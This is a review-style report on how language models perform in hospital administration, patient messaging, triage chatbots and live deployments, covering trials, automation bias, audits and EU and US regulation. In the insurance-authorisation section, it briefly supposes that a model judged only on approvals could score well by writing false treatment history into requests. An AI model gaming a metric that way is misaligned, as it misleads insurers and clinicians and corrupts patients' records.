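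*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of model-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. Most used simulated or anonymised messages. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Many clinicians felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent. Researchers often recorded message length and how much the clinician had changed the draft, but neither measure shows whether an edit removed something dangerous or only improved the wording.

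### Billing codes

Hospitals record diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). In the American version, E10.10 means type 1 diabetes with ketoacidosis but no coma, and E11.10 means the same for type 2. With one wrong character, the record would show the wrong disease for the 23-year-old in the earlier example.

Models' F1-scores on MedHELM's billing test, which counts only exact matches, ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. If a model and a hospital coder each listed ten codes for a patient, they would have about two in common at the lowest score and three or four at the highest.

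Some mismatches between a model's codes and the recorded ones may be the human coder's mistakes. *Automatic ICD coding using LLMs*, a systematic review of research up to January 2025, describes manual coding as error-prone and the accuracy of language models as uncertain. As with triage levels assigned by nurses, scoring a model against past codes counts its corrections as errors.

Wrong codes often look plausible. Medical Economics' *MEC Practice Academy 11.19* describes an early test in which GPT-3.5 tended to produce codes that were accurate but too general. For the young man with ketoacidosis, E10.8, "type 1 diabetes with unspecified complications", would be true but would leave out the emergency. A model can also invent a code, such as E10.12. Billing software can reject an invented code by checking the official list, but it would accept E11.10, a real code for a different disease.

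Results look much better when doctors judge the diagnoses behind the codes. *MedHELM* gave OpenAI's o3-mini a score of 0.24 for billing codes. In *Large Language Models Improve Coding Accuracy and Reimbursement*, a study of 100 newborns in intensive care, physicians judged the same model's diagnoses to be about as accurate as those of human coders. The two results don't contradict each other, because the newborn study covered a single specialty and a diagnosis can be right even if it doesn't match the code on file. But either result alone would give a hospital a misleading idea of what the model can do.

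The newborn study also estimates that using the model could raise revenue by 18%, partly because the model identified more serious diagnoses. If those diagnoses were correct, the hospital had been undercharging, but if some were wrong, the insurer would overpay and the child's record would list an illness the child never had. Hospitals have more financial reason to look for diagnoses their coders missed than for ones the model exaggerated.

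### Insurance authorisation

Doctors can use an LLM to draft an authorisation request, and the insurer may use older prediction software to help decide whether to approve it. This software works from structured data and might estimate how many days of nursing care a patient will need. It does not write text, so a wrongful refusal based on its estimate is not evidence about LLMs. A test of LLM-drafted requests also would not show how often insurers wrongly refuse treatment.

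There is hardly any evidence on how well LLMs draft these requests. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* lists authorisation letters among the time-consuming tasks that evaluations often overlook, but doesn't test them itself. A useful study would check each letter against the patient's record and count refusals and days until treatment. If it measured only approvals, a model could score well by writing that the woman with arthritis had tried drugs she never took.

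### Low risk against little review

Hospitals have good reason to automate administrative work first, since many clerical mistakes harm nobody and the volume of messages exhausts staff. But high volume turns a small risk into regular errors. If 20 doctors each receive 150 messages a day, and one message in 1,000 describes an emergency, the clinic receives three emergency messages a day. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised 17 out of 26 emergencies. At that rate, it would put about one emergency a day in the queue for review within 24 to 48 hours. A doctor with 36 seconds per message has little time to find it sooner.

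The argument that these tasks are safe also depends on someone being able to tell harmless messages from dangerous ones, which the models did badly. The decision to automate a task should depend more on how its errors would be noticed than on whether it counts as administrative. Software can reject a code that doesn't exist, and staff will notice a double booking when both patients arrive. But a real code for the wrong disease may go unnoticed for years, and a symptom mentioned in the last line of a booking request may be missed until the patient gets worse.

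A hospital could therefore let a model handle bookings and forms but have a person read every message that mentions a new symptom, whatever the patient is asking for. Detecting a symptom in a message is easier than judging how urgent it is, though the hospital would still need to test how often the model missed one. A nurse would read the message from the man with chest pain, but she would also read many about mild coughs and sore knees, so the hospital would save less time than if the model sorted everything.

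## Trials in which patients and clinicians use the model

Most of the tests described so far scored what a model wrote after researchers had given it the facts. In practice, a person decides what to tell the model and what to do with its answer, and can get either wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that patients mention the decisive symptom 80% of the time, the model then gives the right advice 90% of the time, and patients follow it 80% of the time. About 58% would reach the right care this way, and if the model's advice were always right, the figure would rise only to 64%.

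Trials with human users test the model and the people using it together. In a British trial, chatbots did not help members of the public choose the right level of care. A chatbot saved specialists time in a hospital trial in China, but the trial did not measure safety. In an American simulation, doctors who checked draft replies to patients missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

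For the British trial, Bean and colleagues had three doctors write ten scenarios, with causes ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on which of five dispositions, from self-care to calling an ambulance, was right. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used one of GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers), without knowing which. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, and each group gave 600 responses in total. In each scenario, participants imagined they were the patient, chose a disposition and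 named the conditions behind their choice.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Participant named one | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less | 47% |
| Model alone chose the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
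| Participant chose the right disposition | 44.2% or less | 44.2% or less | 44.2% or less | about 43% |

The control group's figures come from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, a news report on the trial. People with a chatbot were worse at naming a relevant condition than people without one, and no better at choosing where to go for care. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the scenario was.

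The result for dispositions matters more for triage than the result for conditions, though it is less dramatic. The models alone chose the wrong disposition almost half the time, so a participant who gave the model every fact and followed its advice would still often have chosen the wrong disposition. With 600 responses per group, the trial can't rule out that a chatbot helped or hurt by five or six percentage points.

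Participants who had used GPT-4o did not seem to notice the lack of benefit. They were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes.

### Where the information was lost

The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the full scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with participants, partly because participants left things out. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Seven of these participants added symptoms later. One person whose scenario described gallstones never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

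In about half or more of the conversations in which a model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant's final answer did not include one. Choosing was difficult because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, which is little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

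The models also made mistakes of their own. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. Another recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number, although the participants were in the UK.

In one pair of transcripts, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of bleeding around the brain, although Bean and colleagues present the answers as inconsistent responses to similar messages. A doctor would have asked the first person how the headache started. Even without a sudden onset, GPT-4o's advice to that person was dangerous, because the other symptoms can mean meningitis.

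### Simulated patients are easier to help

Trials with human participants are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a second model play the patient. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with 300 simulated conversations. The simulated patients chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time, compared with about 43% for human participants, and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time.

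The simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten got the disposition right or all ten got it wrong. Their scores poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. For GPT-4o, people scored about three points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated.

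Exam scores did not predict the results either. On 236 licensing-exam questions about the same illnesses, the models sometimes scored above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of their users gave the right answer.

The trial was also partly artificial, because its participants were not ill. They may forget to mention a scripted detail, such as where the pain is, that someone actually in pain is unlikely to leave out. But real patients may be frightened or confused, and they have no clear description of their symptoms to copy from. The trial can't show which of these differences matters more.

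### Newer models and the first reply

All three models in the British trial date from 2024, and newer models score much higher on written cases. Better medical knowledge alone would not close the gap between the models' performance and their users', because the models could already produce most of the correct answers. To close it, a newer model would have to prompt users for missing facts and make its main advice harder to overlook.

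There is some evidence that models from mid-2026 still give advice before they have gathered enough information. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026) tested three models on four cases in which the patient's first message is vague and signs of danger emerge later. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

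In one opening message, the patient blamed vomiting on food poisoning. The patient turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped insulin, so this could have been ketoacidosis, the same emergency that the ChatGPT Health study used. None of the three models' first replies included a question about long-term illness or regular medicines. All three did better with "chest hurt", where their replies began with emergency warning signs and questions, so the models seem weaker when a message sounds harmless.

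Hua and colleagues then added a general instruction to ask a few urgent questions first, correct unsafe plans and end with a summary that the patient could read to a clinician. None of the 12 first replies now began with home-care advice, and ten conversations included a summary, up from none. Yet only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient the decisive question, about illness or medicines, at the start.

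The study had no human participants and ran each case once per model in each condition. A trial registration on Syfrah describes a more direct follow-up, in which members of the public use either DeepSeek or a search engine. The trial will record each person's first guess before they get help. Bean and colleagues did not record first guesses, so they could not show whether a chatbot had changed a particular person's mind for better or worse.

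### A chatbot that interviews patients before the specialist

Patients may do better when they see a clinician after using the chatbot. Tao, Zhou and colleagues tested this at two large hospitals in western China (*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, 2026). Their chatbot, PreA, runs on GPT-4o mini. It asks about the patient's symptoms and history, then writes a referral report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

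The researchers randomly assigned patients in the waiting room to use PreA alone, to use it with a medical assistant's help, or not to use it. The analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists from 24 disciplines. Before each consultation, the specialist read PreA's report or, for the control group, a report that gave only the patient's age and sex.

| Outcome | PreA alone | No PreA | Source |
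|---|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes | Records |
| Help with coordinating care (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 | Specialists |
| Ease of communication (1 to 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 | Patients |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.99 | 3.41 | Patients |

The first three outcomes in the table were the trial's main ones. Results were almost the same when an assistant helped patients use the chatbot, so most could evidently use it alone. None of the outcomes in the table concerns safety, and the trial did not count missed diagnoses, repeat visits or patients who came to harm.

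The time saving is the most reliable result because it comes from records rather than opinions. Counting the time specialists spent reading the reports reduces it from 29% to about 24%. The saving also required patients to spend about three and a half minutes with the chatbot. Specialists who took part saw more patients per shift than similar colleagues who did not (28.5 against 24.8), but the researchers did not assign specialists at random, and doctors partly control their own pace.

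Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, points out that a four-minute consultation is already short, so a shorter one is not necessarily better. He also notes that patients knew whether they had used PreA, and that specialists could easily tell its full report from one with only an age and sex. Almost any written history would have seemed more helpful than an age and sex alone.

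The trial also could not test whether PreA is safe as a gatekeeper. The patients had already come to hospital to see a specialist, so a bad answer from the chatbot could not have sent anyone home.

### Did the specialists copy the chatbot?

A wrong diagnosis in PreA's report could still have misled the specialist through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. To look for this bias, Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish notes on patients who had used PreA from notes on patients who had not. The classifier did little better than chance, which the researchers call compelling evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt the chatbot's conclusions.

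Two things weaken this evidence. The researchers had specialists view the report on the patient's phone so that nobody could paste it into the notes, and a hospital that put the report into its record system would lose this protection. The researchers also used the classifier to detect a general difference between two sets of notes. If PreA had misled specialists about 2% of the patients, that would have affected only about a dozen of the 576 notes from PreA patients, too few to make the two sets look different.

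A direct comparison of PreA's reports with specialists' notes also has gaps. PreA's diagnosis agreed with the specialist's in 66.7% of cases and the two rarely disagreed, but in more than a quarter of cases the specialist had not written down a diagnosis. Reviewers rated PreA's reports much better than the specialists' notes, but this rating included cases where the notes were blank and excluded cases where the report and the notes disagreed, which are the most likely to contain PreA's mistakes.

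*AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics* (Chitla, Cui and Li, 2026) describes another registered Chinese trial, which should test copying more directly. Its software drafts content for the medical record, which doctors can accept, change or replace with their own notes. The outcomes include whether the drafts distort doctors' decisions.

### Planted errors in draft replies

Researchers can measure how well clinicians check a model's work by giving them drafts with known errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises one such simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025). Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 patient messages with draft replies. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The doctors could edit each reply before "sending" it.

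On average, the 20 doctors failed to correct 66.6% of the faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each of the four errors, so none was easy to spot, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

According to Medical Economics, Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. If so, a better model could make its remaining errors harder to catch. More than a fifth of the drafts in the simulation were faulty, and doctors who saw only one bad draft in a hundred would have even less reason to stay alert.

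The study had no group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so it can't show how often doctors make similar mistakes unaided. Doctors in a clinic may also know the patient, which would help them notice a wrong fact. But even if doctors in a clinic caught twice as many errors as those in the simulation, a third of the faulty replies would still reach patients.

### Automation bias among experienced clinicians

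The review *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two forms of automation bias: following wrong advice despite evidence against it, and failing to act because the system gave no prompt. The second is the greater danger when the system leaves something out, such as the missing apixaban instruction.

The clearest measurements of the first form come from studies of X-ray reading rather than studies of language models. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed an AI product had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions and made 12 of them wrong.

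| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The first ten suggestions were always right, which built trust before the errors began. Piloting a tool on easy cases could have the same effect on hospital staff.

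Language models can also cite sources, which should make checking easier. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions each made 16 pairs of decisions. The researchers did not tell them that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. The model made the physicians more accurate overall but also led them to rely on it when they should not have.

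Checking might be even harder in practice. The researchers left out questions for which the model cited more than five passages, because reading so many would have taken the physicians too long, but busy clinicians cannot leave those questions out.

### Clinicians who ignore good advice

Clinicians can also trust a model too little. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where most patients see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, rather than doctors. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without a model that read their notes and raised a red alert when something looked wrong or harmful.

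An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged the model's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. At most 195 of those were decisions to follow the advice fully, so in at least 521 cases an officer disregarded some or all of the advice without justification.

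In this trial, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. An independent review linked none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the model. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

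Officers with the model also wrote more complete notes and more appropriate treatment plans, but this did not clearly reduce treatment failures. This result is a reason for caution about the blinded document reviews, which measured text quality, not patient outcomes.

### When a reviewer catches the error

Reviewers catch errors, but how many they catch depends on what they can see, what they know and how long a check takes. Having a person review the output therefore does not make these systems safe in every case.

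How often clinicians catch the model's errors depends heavily on the kind of error. In the children's emergency department trial that Yesil reported, clinicians caught most of the model's unsupported additions but few of its wrongly expanded abbreviations. An invented fact may stand out to someone who has just treated the child, but finding a wrong expansion requires checking the original note.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. A triage nurse who doubts the triage level a model assigned can measure the patient's blood pressure again in a minute, but a doctor who doubts a medication list may have to search a week of notes, which few have time to do. Correcting errors also takes time, as Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*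 (2026) points out about draft replies.

The same review found that trainees and non-specialists were more likely to agree with wrong outputs. This matters in hospitals, where junior doctors write many of the discharge summaries. Explanations from the model sometimes increased trust in wrong answers, so they are not a reliable remedy.

Hospitals also cannot rely on clinicians to know when they are at risk of being swayed by a model. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee family doctors in Germany, most of the trainees said that the decision remained theirs. One said of a model's answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." But three acknowledged a case in which a model's output had almost swayed them strongly.

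A hospital could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in a small share of drafts and using software to stop any faulty draft from reaching a patient. The planted errors should include omissions and plausible wrong details as well as obvious inventions, because reviewers who catch most inventions may still miss the other kinds. They should also be rare, since reviewers who expect an error in every fifth draft will read more carefully than usual.

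## Live deployments, incident reports and safety rules

Once a hospital puts a model into daily use, the model's errors can reach patients, and staff have no set of correct answers to compare its output against. They learn how well it works from the cases they check and the mistakes that people notice. Two tools at Stanford did well on the cases that doctors checked, but in both projects the doctors checked only a minority of cases and largely chose which ones.

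### Screening surgical patients at Stanford

At Stanford, a team of hospitalists and the surgeons share the care of surgical patients who have other serious illnesses. *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool* (Wang, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) describes software that screens the next day's operating list for these patients. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the anaesthetist's note and the medication list with fixed criteria, such as diabetes or a past stroke. It labels each patient "affirmative", "maybe" or "negative" and quotes the evidence. A hospitalist then makes the decision.

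Between September 2025 and February 2026, the tool sorted 6,193 cases and recommended 1,582 of them for consultation. That is 26%. The paper's abstract gives 23%, which is the share with the stronger "affirmative" label alone. Doctors recorded their own decisions in 1,077 cases:

| Tool's label | Cases | Cases with a doctor's decision | Doctor chose to see the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 1,429 | 435 (30%) | 272 |
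| Maybe | 153 | 52 (34%) | 12 |
| Negative | 4,611 | 590 (13%) | 19 |

Measured against these decisions, the tool had a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.74, with "affirmative" and "maybe" both counting as recommendations.

However, doctors were more than twice as likely to record a decision when the tool had recommended a patient, which makes missed patients look rarer than they are. If the unchecked cases in each row of the table resemble the checked ones, the tool missed about 148 patients rather than 19. Its sensitivity would then be about 86%, and its specificity would rise to about 87%.

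Wang and colleagues reviewed the charts of all 19 patients whom the tool had labelled "negative" and a doctor wanted to see:

| Cause | Patients |
|---|---|
| The criteria left out a relevant condition | 7 |
| The doctor overlooked that another medical group managed the patient | 3 |
| The doctor probably clicked the wrong answer | 3 |
| A complication arose after the tool had run | 2 |
| The anaesthetist's note was missing or incomplete | 2 |
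| The model overlooked a listed condition | 2 |

They estimate that at least eight of the 19 were not real misses and attribute only two to the model. The hospital can use this breakdown to decide what to repair, but the breakdown makes the tool sound safer than it is. A patient whose illness isn't on the list given to the model goes without a consultation even if the model follows that list perfectly. For example, the published instructions to the model omit kidney disease, although the paper's list of criteria includes chronic kidney disease and dialysis.

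The instructions also tell the model to answer "negative" when the record doesn't support any criterion, so a patient whose note has little detail can look healthy. The software is more cautious when it can't interpret the model's answer. It labels the patient "maybe", and a doctor gets a prompt to review the case. It should do the same when a note is missing.

### When doctors see the answer first

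The doctors whose decisions served as the reference standard had usually seen the tool's label and its reasons. If the tool wrongly labels a case "negative" and the doctor accepts the label without checking, the study counts the tool's miss as a correct answer.

Doctors also miss patients when no tool is influencing them. Before the launch, Wang and colleagues compared routine decisions on 232 past cases with a careful chart review. The hospitalists had identified only 55% of the patients who met the criteria.

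Suppose 200 patients need a consultation, and the tool recommends 180 of them and misses 20. Its true sensitivity is 90%. If doctors find 11 of the 20 missed patients (55%), the measured sensitivity is 180 out of 191, or 94%. If the "negative" label makes doctors less careful and they find only five, the measured sensitivity rises to 97%, even though the tool still misses 20 patients.

The same reference standard can also make the tool look less accurate than it is. Wang and colleagues reviewed 15 patients whom the tool had recommended but a doctor had declined as not complex enough, and whom the team never saw. Six clearly met the criteria, so some of the cases counted as the tool's false alarms were doctors' errors.

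The paper reports no patient safety events in six months, but the study measured labels and doctors' decisions and left patients' outcomes to future research. A preventable complication after a missed consultation might not have appeared in its data as a safety event.

### Auditing the cases nobody flagged

To estimate how many patients a tool misses, a hospital has to review a random sample of the cases the tool did not recommend. Suppose Stanford drew 300 of its 4,611 "negative" cases and reviewers found no misses. By the rule of three, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 46 patients. If the reviewers found three misses, the best estimate would be about 46 patients, with an upper limit of about 120.

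At ten minutes a chart, the audit would take 50 hours. Reviewing only 100 charts would save 33 hours, but even if the reviewers found no missed patients in that sample, there could still be up to about 138 overall.

The 590 "negative" cases that Stanford's doctors checked are a larger but non-random sample. A doctor may have responded because a case looked odd, the list was short that day, or she liked the project. Nobody can calculate a reliable limit for the other 4,021 cases without knowing why the doctors responded.

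Reviewers in an audit should not see the tool's label. If every chart is a "negative", they know the label anyway, so the hospital should mix in some recommended cases. It could also draw extra charts from groups in which it expects more errors, such as patients with incomplete notes. This finds more errors to learn from, but the hospital must then weight the results, because the miss rate among patients with incomplete notes is a poor guide to the rate among everyone else.

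### Silent running and re-testing

In silent running, a hospital runs the tool on current patients but hides the results from the staff who treat them. Doctors make their decisions as usual, and someone later compares those decisions with the tool's results. The tool can't influence the doctors, but they can still miss patients on their own, so the hospital also needs a careful chart review of some cases.

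Silent running also shows how well the tool works on live data. In Stanford's study, o3-mini's specificity was at least 0.95 on past cases, but 0.74 in the live use that followed. Doctors rejected 203 of the recommendations they responded to, at least 73 of them for logistical reasons rather than because of the patient's health. In 30 cases the level of care was wrong, often because the patient was due to go to intensive care, where the team does not consult. Another 22 patients were under a service that the team does not work with, 11 belonged to an outside medical group, and 10 had been switched to outpatient surgery on the day. A few weeks of silent running would probably have revealed most of these problems before they affected any doctor.

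The method is ethically difficult because the tool may flag a patient in danger when nobody is looking at its output. For next-day surgery, one solution is for doctors to record their decisions before they see the tool's label. The hospital gets an independent decision, and the patient still benefits from the second look. A triage nurse could do the same in under a minute, and a department could keep doing it on randomly chosen days after the launch.

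A good result applies only to the version that the hospital tested. Before choosing o3-mini, Wang and colleagues ran several models in the same software on the 232 past cases:

| Model | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 |
| o3-mini | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.23 |

Replacing GPT-4o with its cheaper version would have made the tool miss about three-quarters of the patients it was supposed to find. GPT-5, a newer and generally stronger model, did no better than o3-mini. A hospital that rents a model will eventually have to replace it, and it can't assume that the replacement will be at least as good at this task.

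The hospital should therefore keep a fixed set of cases, including past failures, and rerun it whenever the model, the instructions or the layout of the records changes. Staff need to review only the cases where the old and new versions produce different results. The set becomes less useful as a test if developers keep adjusting the instructions until the model gets every case right. Stanford's team refined its instructions on the same 232 cases during development, so the live results are a better guide to the model's performance.

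### Discharge drafts at Stanford

Stanford's second tool, MedAgentBrief, drafts the account of the hospital stay for the discharge summary. Stanford University (2026) says doctors need 15 to 30 minutes to write a summary without the tool. According to Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries*, 11 physicians in a Stanford unit at Sequoia Hospital received drafts for their patients by secure email every day for ten weeks. *JAMA Network Open* published the results in May 2026.

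TechTarget reports that the tool produced 1,274 daily drafts, which covered 384 discharges. The physicians used some of the generated text in 57% of the final summaries. They also gave safety feedback on 100 drafts:

| Physicians' feedback | Share of the 100 drafts |
|---|---|
| At least one omission | 25% |
| At least one inaccuracy | 20% |
| At least one hallucination | 2% |
| No potential for harm | 88% |

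One draft was rated as likely moderate harm, but two independent investigators then reviewed it and decided that it posed no risk. A fair check would also have included some of the drafts rated harmless, since a doctor who overlooked an omission would have rated the draft harmless.

Unlike the reviewers in most blinded studies, the physicians who gave the feedback were treating the patients and could notice a missing event from memory. But they were busy, and the doctors in Biro's simulation failed to correct two-thirds of faulty drafts. The 25% figure for omissions counts only those that physicians noticed and took the time to report.

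The 100 rated drafts are only 8% of the total, and the result depends on who chose to rate them and when. Physicians might rate a draft because it contained an annoying mistake, which would make the tool look worse than it was, or delete a useless draft without rating it, which would make the tool look better. If physicians were twice as likely to rate a potentially harmful draft as a harmless one, the true share of potentially harmful drafts would be about 6%, rather than the 12% in the feedback. If they were half as likely, it would be about 21%. Asking for a rating on every tenth draft would have taken about the same effort and removed most of this uncertainty.

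The ratings also apply to drafts before editing, so they don't show which errors remained in the 57% of summaries that used the text, or whether the summaries written without it were better. The physicians reported less burnout after using the tool, but 11 people are too few to tell how much of the change was due to the drafts.

### A false diagnosis in London

In 2025, a man in his mid-20s received a letter inviting him to an eye screening for people with diabetes. He didn't have diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reviewed his records and reconstructed what had happened:

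1. The man went to hospital with severe tonsillitis.
2. His family doctor's practice used Annie, a tool from the company Anima Health, to suggest codes and summaries for incoming documents. Around the time of his hospital visit, Annie generated a summary that did not mention tonsillitis. It described chest pain and probable angina, type 2 diabetes, and a list of medicines with doses, none of which was true. It gave the sender as "Health Hospital" in "Health City".
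3. A member of staff noticed the mistakes and began to correct them, but got distracted and saved the original version by accident.
4. The screening invitation followed, presumably because of the false diagnosis in his record.
5. The man assumed that the letter was a clerical error. He happened to have a blood test the next day, and the nurse there asked about his diabetes. They looked through his notes together and found the summary.
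6. He requested his full records and saw that the entry carried the label "generated by Annie AI".

An NHS representative called the incident a "one-off case of human error" and told Nolan that a person has to review every document. Another NHS employee replied that such mistakes are fairly inevitable if the software produces completely inaccurate summaries. Anima Health did not respond to Nolan's questions.

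Both explanations are partly right. A person did save the wrong version, but the software had generated a false history for a patient and allowed the uncorrected draft into the record. The made-up address looks like text from a sample document, so Annie may not have been summarising the hospital's letter, but Nolan's article doesn't establish whether it was.

This case differs from the usual worry about automation bias because the reviewer did not trust the draft. Review failed after the error had been found, so telling staff to read more carefully would not have helped. An interface that kept the draft out of the record until someone approved a final version might have helped. Stanford's emailed drafts had a crude form of this protection, since they reached the record only if a doctor put them there.

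The consequences were mild, partly by luck. If the man had arrived unconscious at an emergency department before his blood test, staff could have found a false heart condition and a false medication list in his notes.

### What incident reports miss

The London case came to light because the false diagnosis triggered a letter to someone who knew it was wrong. If a summary left out a real diagnosis of diabetes, the patient would get no screening invitation and wouldn't know that one was due, so nobody would report the error until his eyesight failed. Invented facts are therefore more likely to be reported as incidents than omissions are, although omissions were more common in most of the document reviews.

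Reports also lack a denominator. One false summary in a hundred would be far more serious than one in ten million, but the article about Annie doesn't give the number of documents the tool had processed. A hospital with many reports may simply have staff who are good at noticing and reporting errors.

Earlier failures in software other than language models show that one fault can affect many patients before anyone notices. *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) cites a failure in the national breast screening system that affected 122,000 women and a coding error in a heart-risk calculator that affected 270,000 people. In 2018, an error in the document system Docman forced staff to review thousands of documents by hand, and Grimes and Oskrochi think it may have caused undetected harm.

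Even a reported error may not be traced to a model. The patient in London could trace his false diagnosis because the entry had a label. Without the label, the practice might have blamed a typing mistake. A useful report would include the source document, the model's draft, the version that staff saved, and the versions of the model and its instructions. Investigators could then run the document through the model again to see whether the error recurs.

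Unlike audits, incident reports show how an error gets from a draft into a record and then a letter, and which safeguards failed. This error may be so rare that an audit of 300 summaries would probably have missed it.

### Rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on systems that it classes as high-risk, and its list of these includes emergency patient triage. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of what the entry covers:

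| High-risk | Outside this entry |
|---|---|
| Software that prioritises patients in an emergency department | Software that schedules medical appointments |
| A chatbot that judges the urgency of mental health crises | Software that transcribes emergency calls without classifying them |
| Software that helps a call handler recognise life-threatening emergencies | Software that estimates recovery times to plan beds |

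The Commission leaves appointment scheduling out of this entry because it "does not relate to life-threatening emergencies". Most bookings don't, but a patient may mention new chest pain in a booking request. The entry's examples also don't include sorting specialist referrals or drafting discharge summaries, though the Act may cover such tools in another way, for instance as medical devices.

A system on the EU's high-risk list stays there even if a person makes the final decision. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, explains that human oversight is one of the duties that come with a high-risk system, along with duties on data, documentation and registration. A hospital would still have those duties if a nurse confirmed each triage level.

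The duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act and set these dates:

- **2 December 2027:** systems on the Act's own list, which includes emergency triage.
- **2 August 2028:** systems that are high-risk because they are, or are part of, regulated products such as medical devices.
- **2 August 2030:** the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including ones already in use.

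Other systems already in use when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A system's exemption could therefore depend on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists one standard, on quality management, as published and the rest as still in development.

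Lawyers may also disagree about which date applies to a triage tool that is a medical device. Osborne Clarke reads the draft as applying both routes at once, which would point to December 2027. Under the Commission's text, the listed entry applies where the route for regulated products does not, which would point to August 2028. Existing medical device law applies in the meantime.

### Rules in the United States

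American law excludes some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that the clinician must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation. In January, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on how it interprets the exclusion, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

A nurse assessing a possible stroke has no time to study a model's reasoning. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that, in the FDA's view, software for time-critical decisions may not give the clinician a chance to independently review the basis for its recommendations. Such software can therefore remain a regulated device. The FDA has relaxed its approach to some software that gives a single recommendation, but Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision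 Support Software* (2026) notes that this doesn't apply to software that predicts time-critical events.

Covington also points out that the FDA has not defined "time-critical". Emergency department triage surely qualifies. Stanford's surgical tool, which gives doctors a day's notice and quotes the note, probably doesn't. A referral letter about a patient who could lose her sight within days falls somewhere in between.

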